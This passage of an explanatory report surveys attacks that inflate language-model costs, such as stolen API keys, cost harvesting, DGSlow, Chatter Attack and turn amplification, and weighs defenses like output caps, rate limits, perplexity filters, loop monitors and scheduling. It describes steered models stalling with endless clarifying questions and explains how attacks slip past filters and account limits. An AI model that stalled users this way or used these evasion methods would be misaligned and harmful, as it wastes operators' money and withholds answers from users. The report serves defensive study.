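Theft of credentials has caused much larger, documented losses. In what security companies call LLMjacking, an attacker steals an API key (a code that gives software access to a paid model) or takes over a cloud account, and uses the model at the victim's expense or sells access to others. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Google's Mandiant business saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day, and total charges of up to $1 million at some organizations.

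*Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* (Shivam, 2026) describes a case from a report by the security company CrowdStrike. In May 2026, an attacker with a compromised cloud account sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before throttling slowed the traffic. Many of the requests seemed to come from customers who had bought access from the attacker. These customers presumably wanted ordinary, useful replies, so the harm came from the number of requests and the theft of the account. CrowdStrike's report doesn't give the final bill.

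At 12 cents per reply, running up $100,000 in charges in a day would take more than 830,000 long replies, or nearly ten every second. An ordinary chat account would probably hit a limit long before that, but a company's cloud account may allow far more traffic, which is why stolen access matters so much.

Some attackers do want to increase the victim's bill. CrowdStrike calls this "cost harvesting" and found that it was the most common technique in the "impact" category of a widely used catalogue of attacks on AI. That category made up 8% of the techniques CrowdStrike observed. This is better evidence of a motive than Bitsight's dark-web results, but as Shivam describes it, cost harvesting also depends on compromised access. An attacker who already controls a paid account can send more requests, so they have little need for an input that stops the model from ending its reply.

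Deployed chatbots have also produced runaway or nonsensical text without an attacker. In February 2024, ChatGPT gave some users rambling and repetitive replies. OpenAI traced the fault to a software update that made the model output the wrong words on certain processors. In 2025, users of Google's Gemini posted replies in which it repeated the same line of self-criticism dozens of times. Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google, called this an infinite looping bug and said the company was working on a fix. An operator who finds a runaway reply in the logs therefore can't assume someone attacked the service.

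## Limits, detectors and training against over-long output

An output cap limits the length of a reply whether the cause is an attack, a bug or a hard question, because the software counts tokens and stops the model at a fixed number. Detectors are more selective but make mistakes, and training can make long replies rarer without ruling them out. Li and colleagues tested none of these defenses against their DGSlow attack, so the measurements of how well the defenses work come from attacks on other models.

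### Output caps

A length cap affects only the replies that reach it. Replies under the DGSlow attack averaged 22 to 39 tokens, so a cap of 64 would leave most of them untouched. If every token had the same chance of ending the reply, about 8% of replies would pass 64 tokens at an average of 25.72 (DialoGPT on Persona-Chat), and 19% at an average of 38.82 (T5 on Empathetic Dialogues). A cap of 20 would shorten many more of them but, on the same assumption, would also cut off about a quarter of normal replies averaging 15 tokens.

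Large chatbots need caps of thousands of tokens, which still permit costly replies. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, a reply that reaches a cap of 8,192 tokens costs about 8 cents, about 18 times as much as an ordinary 450-token reply. The right cap also depends on the task. When Miao and colleagues attacked DeepSeek-V4-Pro, its output on school arithmetic averaged 2,860 tokens. Without an attack, the same model averaged 5,980 tokens on Terminal Bench 2.0, a set of technical tasks carried out by typing commands. A cap high enough for the Terminal Bench tasks would rarely limit the attack on arithmetic.

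Even without an attack, replies to the same prompt vary widely in length. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) collected 100 replies to each of 1,000 real chat prompts. On average, a prompt's 99th-percentile reply length was 10.8 times its median. Even if an operator knew the median for every prompt and capped replies at ten times that length, the cap would cut off roughly 1% of legitimate replies.

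### Work that a cap doesn't count

A cap can limit a program's output without reducing the work it does. Gu and colleagues illustrate this with software that finds objects in images. The software first proposes many boxes, then compares them and removes duplicates. In one test, a limit of ten final boxes reduced the output under attack from between 152 and 300 boxes to between six and eight. But the software applied the limit after making the comparisons, so it may have done just as much work. To limit that work, the cap has to apply to the number of boxes being compared.

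A model generates its output one token at a time, so a limit on output tokens normally limits the computation used for writing too. It doesn't limit the computation used to read a long input, and it fails if it counts only visible tokens. If a service allows 500 visible tokens and the model writes 12,000 reasoning tokens before a 100-token answer, the answer is well within the limit, but the operator has paid for 12,100 tokens.

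The cap should therefore count reasoning tokens as the model writes them. The software could end the reasoning a few hundred tokens before the cap so that the model has room to answer. The answer might be worse, but the user would still receive one.

Gu and colleagues also warn that separate limits don't limit the task as a whole. If each call to a model is capped at 8,192 tokens, an agent that makes 20 calls can still write more than 160,000 tokens.

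### Limits on users

Miao and colleagues tested a range of defenses on a simulated service running R1-7B. A request arrived every two to four seconds for 50 minutes, and one in ten requests was an attack. The attacker had 20 accounts and five IP addresses.

| Defense | Replies in progress | Time to first token | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.2 | 22.4 ms | 78.8 |
| Attack, no defense | 17.4 | 40.1 ms | 60.3 |
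| Cap of 8,192 tokens | 6.2 | 30.0 ms | 71.3 |
| Rate limits per user | 16.4 | 42.9 ms | 56.0 |
| Spending cap, single account | 13.2 | 33.3 ms | 64.5 |
| Spending cap, rotating accounts | 15.6 | 53.8 ms | 45.8 |
| Address blocking, single address | 7.4 | 36.8 ms | 60.1 |
| Address blocking, rotating addresses | 19.3 | 43.8 ms | 52.9 |
| Lower priority for suspicious accounts | 15.6 | 27.0 ms | 56.3 |
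| Early termination | 26.0 | 68.0 ms | 44.2 |
| Filter for improbable input | 11.0 | 38.8 ms | 58.8 |
| Loop detection | 9.1 | 39.6 ms | 58.6 |
| Reasoning monitor | 6.2 | 31.4 ms | 67.5 |

Simple arithmetic roughly predicts the result for the output cap. An attack arrived every 30 seconds on average, and at 71.3 tokens a second, a reply takes 115 seconds to reach 8,192 tokens. About four attack replies would be in progress at any time, along with two ordinary ones. Miao and colleagues point out that even this cap leaves the server with three times its normal load, but a cap of 4,096 tokens would bring the total down to about four replies. The operator can weaken the attack by lowering the cap, but this cuts off more long replies to ordinary users.

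The rate limits did little because they allowed 20 requests and 10,000 tokens per minute, while the attack, spread over 20 accounts, needed only one request per account every ten minutes. In the main tests, R1-7B generated about 86 tokens a second under this attack, or 5,100 a minute, so one long reply at a time could not exceed the token limit. The spending cap failed too, because it allowed each account about 100,000 tokens, or two million across all 20, and the whole attack probably needed no more than 1.5 million.

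Some of the other results are hard to explain. Loop detection led to only three ten-minute bans, about 3% of the attacker's total account time, yet the number of replies in progress fell by almost half. Early termination made congestion worse. Miao and colleagues suggest that later attacks used the freed capacity, but requests arrived at a fixed rate, so ending some replies early shouldn't have increased the load. Results may have varied a lot between runs, so the table is weak evidence for ranking the defenses.

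A daily token budget for each account would catch slow attacks that a one-minute limit misses, although an attacker could still open more accounts. An overall limit on new or unverified accounts closes that gap, but it can also block many legitimate users. Gu and colleagues describe a test of such a limit, called Bounded Escalation, on a cloud service that takes over work from other devices. During a flood of fake identities, it cut the 99th-percentile delay from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds, but the service rejected 52.1% of legitimate requests from unverified devices, up from 2.8%.

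### Limits on turns

Output caps and most detectors work on one reply at a time, so they miss turn amplification. Coalson and colleagues tested preliminary defenses of their own and found them largely ineffective.

A limit on turns directly caps the cost of a conversation. With 50-token messages, 130-token replies and no caching, four turns cost 64% less than eight, but they still cost 2.5 times as much as a direct answer and leave the user without one. The limit would also interrupt a student who needs 20 turns to understand a proof.

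A narrower rule would have the software ask for a best guess only after two or three clarifying questions in a row. The software would have to send that request to a different model, because the steered models in Coalson and colleagues' tests mostly kept stalling when the simulated user demanded an answer. Nobody seems to have tested this rule. A token budget for the whole conversation, including re-sent history, would be a useful fallback.

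### Filters for improbable input

Some attacks add a string of unrelated word fragments to a message. A filter can detect these strings by their high perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average of −log *p* over the text's tokens, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to each token given those before it.

Suppose that every token of an ordinary message has a probability of 0.1, which gives a perplexity of 10. Adding 20 random-looking tokens with a probability of 0.0001 each to a 60-token message raises the perplexity to 56. If a fluent substitution instead lowers the probability of one word in a 15-token message from 0.1 to 0.01, the perplexity rises only to about 12, well within the normal variation between messages. DGSlow chooses replacements that fit the sentence, so a perplexity filter would probably miss most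 of them.

Improbable text can also go undetected in a long document. Adding the same 20 tokens to 1,000 ordinary ones raises the average perplexity only from 10 to 11.5. A filter can avoid this dilution by checking short stretches separately, but it will then flag more part numbers, computer code, unusual names and misspellings.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *PD3F* that perplexity filters detected Geiping and colleagues' repetition attack and the poisoning attack P-DoS, but missed AutoDoS, whose long requests are fluent. A language model asked to judge the request detected AutoDoS but missed P-DoS. The detectors that Gu and colleagues mention did much worse against ReasoningBomb, which got past a check of the input 99.8% of the time and a combined check of input and output 98.4% of the time.

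Attackers can also add the filter's score to their search so that it favors prompts that pass. Gu and colleagues cite an example from image recognition, where attacks adapted in this way defeated all 12 input-cleaning methods that researchers tried.

### Monitors that read the output

Repeated text is easy to detect while the model is writing it. Miao and colleagues flagged a reply if over half of its four-token sequences were repeats or if ordinary file compression shrank it to less than a tenth of its size. These tests work for attacks that make a model repeat a phrase, but Chatter Attack makes it reconsider the same problem in new words. Loop detection caught under 5% of those replies. A second language model used to detect excessive reasoning missed up to 65.6%, because a long attack reply resembles a normal reply to a hard problem.

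Both monitors judged replies only after they were finished, when the server had already generated 10,000 to 15,000 tokens. A loop detector could instead run every few hundred tokens and stop the reply early, but it would sometimes cut off a song lyric, a large table or a list of similar test cases that the user had asked for.

Some operators use a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. This can break a loop, and it makes the end-of-sequence (EOS) token more likely because EOS hasn't yet appeared in the reply. But it also discourages necessary repetition, such as reusing a variable's name in a program. If the software also counts earlier turns, it may penalize the token that ended each previous reply and so make the next reply longer. Miao and colleagues left the penalty off, so their results don't show whether it would weaken Chatter Attack.

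### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives one million requests a day, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest requests. Each day it would flag about 95 attacks and 10,000 honest requests.

| | Requests | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
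| Attacks | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Honest requests | 999,900 | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Fewer than one in 100 flagged requests is an attack. If each attack produces 12,000 tokens at $10 per million, all 100 attacks cost $12 in total. Blocking every flagged request would save about $11 but turn away almost 10,000 legitimate requests. For even half of the flagged requests to be attacks, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 10,500 legitimate requests.

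Waiting for three flags before blocking an account reduces the number of honest users blocked by mistake. If 50,000 honest users each sent 20 requests in a day and the errors were independent, only about 50 would reach three flags. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because someone who often asks hard maths questions will keep triggering a detector that looks for long reasoning. An attacker who sent one request from each of 100 accounts would avoid a block, because no account would reach three flags.

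High scores in a laboratory test can hide this problem. Zhang and colleagues report that on average 99% of the requests their system flagged were attacks, but this share depends on how many attacks the test included. If a test had equal numbers of attacks and honest requests, a detector that caught every attack and wrongly flagged 1% of honest requests would also reach 99%. On the imaginary service, only about 1% of the requests flagged by the same detector would be attacks.

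### Scheduling around long replies

A scheduler can use an uncertain guess about reply length with less risk than a filter can, because a wrong guess delays a request instead of blocking it. RT-LM, a 2023 system that shares several authors with DGSlow, linked ambiguous or vague input to longer output and used this link to predict the length of each reply.

The 2026 scheduling study predicts a range of lengths for each request. Its method, called TIE, gives each request this score:

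score = expected length + *β* × average length of the longest tenth

Requests with the lowest scores go first. The weight *β* rises from 0.1 to 0.5 as the queue grows. Suppose two requests each have an expected reply length of 500 tokens, but the longest tenth of possible replies averages 700 tokens for one and 3,000 for the other. With *β* at 0.5, their scores are 850 (500 + 0.5 × 700) and 2,000 (500 + 0.5 × 3,000), so the riskier request waits. Its score falls by 10% for every 30 seconds of waiting, so after about four minutes it would go ahead of a new request with a score of 850.

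On ordinary chat requests, TIE cut the delay per token by a factor of 2.31 compared with the best rival scheduler. But an attacker might find a message that draws a long reply when the predictor forecasts a short one. A scheduler also doesn't shorten an attack reply once it starts. When Miao and colleagues gave suspicious accounts lower priority, users waited less for the first token, but almost as many replies were in progress as with no defense.

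Zhang and colleagues' system, PD3F, combines scheduling with a limit that depends on each user's record. After each reply, it compares the request's running time, processor use and token counts with those of honest requests, and adjusts the user's reputation score *S*. Users with higher scores go first. The score also sets a soft cap:

soft cap = *L*_min + (*S* / *S*₀) × (*L*_max − *L*_min)

Here *S*₀ is a user's starting score, *L*_max is the service's normal cap and *L*_min is twice the average reply length. If *L*_max is 8,192 tokens and *L*_min is 800, a user whose score has halved gets a soft cap of 4,496 tokens. Past that cap, the software adjusts the score of EOS to make the reply end sooner. A new account starts at *S*₀ and gets the full 8,192 tokens, so an attacker can escape a low score by opening another account.

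Zhang and colleagues tested PD3F on six open models, mainly with ten users who sent five requests each. Under the AutoDoS attack, PD3F raised the rate at which the server completed honest requests by up to about 500% compared with first-come, first-served scheduling. Without an attack, the change in this rate ranged from −5% to +24% on five models, but the rate fell by 40% on the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless write that PD3F preserves normal performance.

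### Training and instructions to be brief

In adversarial training, developers train a model on altered inputs so it learns to handle them normally. Gu and colleagues describe a test on BERT classifiers that save computation by stopping at an early layer when they are confident. An attack called SlowBERT made them use 11.49 layers on average. Training on sentences with about 20% of the words swapped or replaced by synonyms reduced this to between 6.1 and 6.4, but accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by 8 to 18 percentage points. DGSlow also replaces words, so similar training might help against it, but the test didn't involve reply length.

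Developers can also reward short answers during training, for example by giving one point for a correct answer and subtracting 0.0001 points per token. An extra 5,000 tokens would lower the score by 0.5 points, half the value of a correct answer. A penalty that is too high would teach the model to leave out necessary steps. A penalty applied to each reply separately might also encourage turn amplification, because a clarifying question is shorter than an answer.

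CoT-Valve, a related method, adjusts a model's weights to control the length of its reasoning. It shortened the average reasoning on school arithmetic from 741 tokens to 225 and lowered accuracy by less than 0.2%. Gu and colleagues stress that such methods shorten typical replies but don't guarantee a maximum length. Written instructions to be brief are even weaker, since a model may not follow them.

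Miao and colleagues tested two such instructions, CCoT and CoD, along with PD3F, against the white-box version of Chatter Attack on R1-7B. Each cell shows the average number of output tokens, then accuracy.

| Defense | GSM8K | MATH-500 | MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 424; 99.4% | 1,271; 92.5% | 411; 52.3% |
| Attack, no defense | 13,346; 70.4% | 9,578; 16.4% | 7,429; 27.3% |
| CCoT | 7,809; 25.3% | 8,281; 6.8% | 3,913; 15.2% |
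| CoD | 5,088; 34.6% | 4,819; 7.3% | 3,331; 24.5% |
| PD3F | 6,698; 55.9% | 5,092; 14.9% | 4,529; 22.4% |

The defenses shortened the output by 14% to 62%, but it was still 3.8 to 18 times its normal length. Accuracy also fell in all nine cases.

### A combination for a chatbot

For a public chatbot, the evidence favors starting with a hard cap on output length that counts reasoning tokens, varies by task and leaves room for an answer. Of the defenses covered here, only a cap can limit a single reply without recognizing an attack, and it also works on a poisoned model.

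A cap on reply length doesn't stop repeated requests, so the operator also needs token budgets for each account and conversation, measured over hours or days. An overall limit on unverified accounts makes sense only when the service is close to overload, because it turns away many honest users. Scheduling can protect short requests in the meantime. Detectors are better used to lower a request's priority or alert staff than to block anyone automatically. Training for brevity may save money on ordinary traffic, but an operator shouldn't count on it during an attack.

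This combination would do almost nothing against DGSlow. A 26-token reply fits within any reasonable cap or budget, and the operator can tell whether it is worse than the normal reply only by checking its content.
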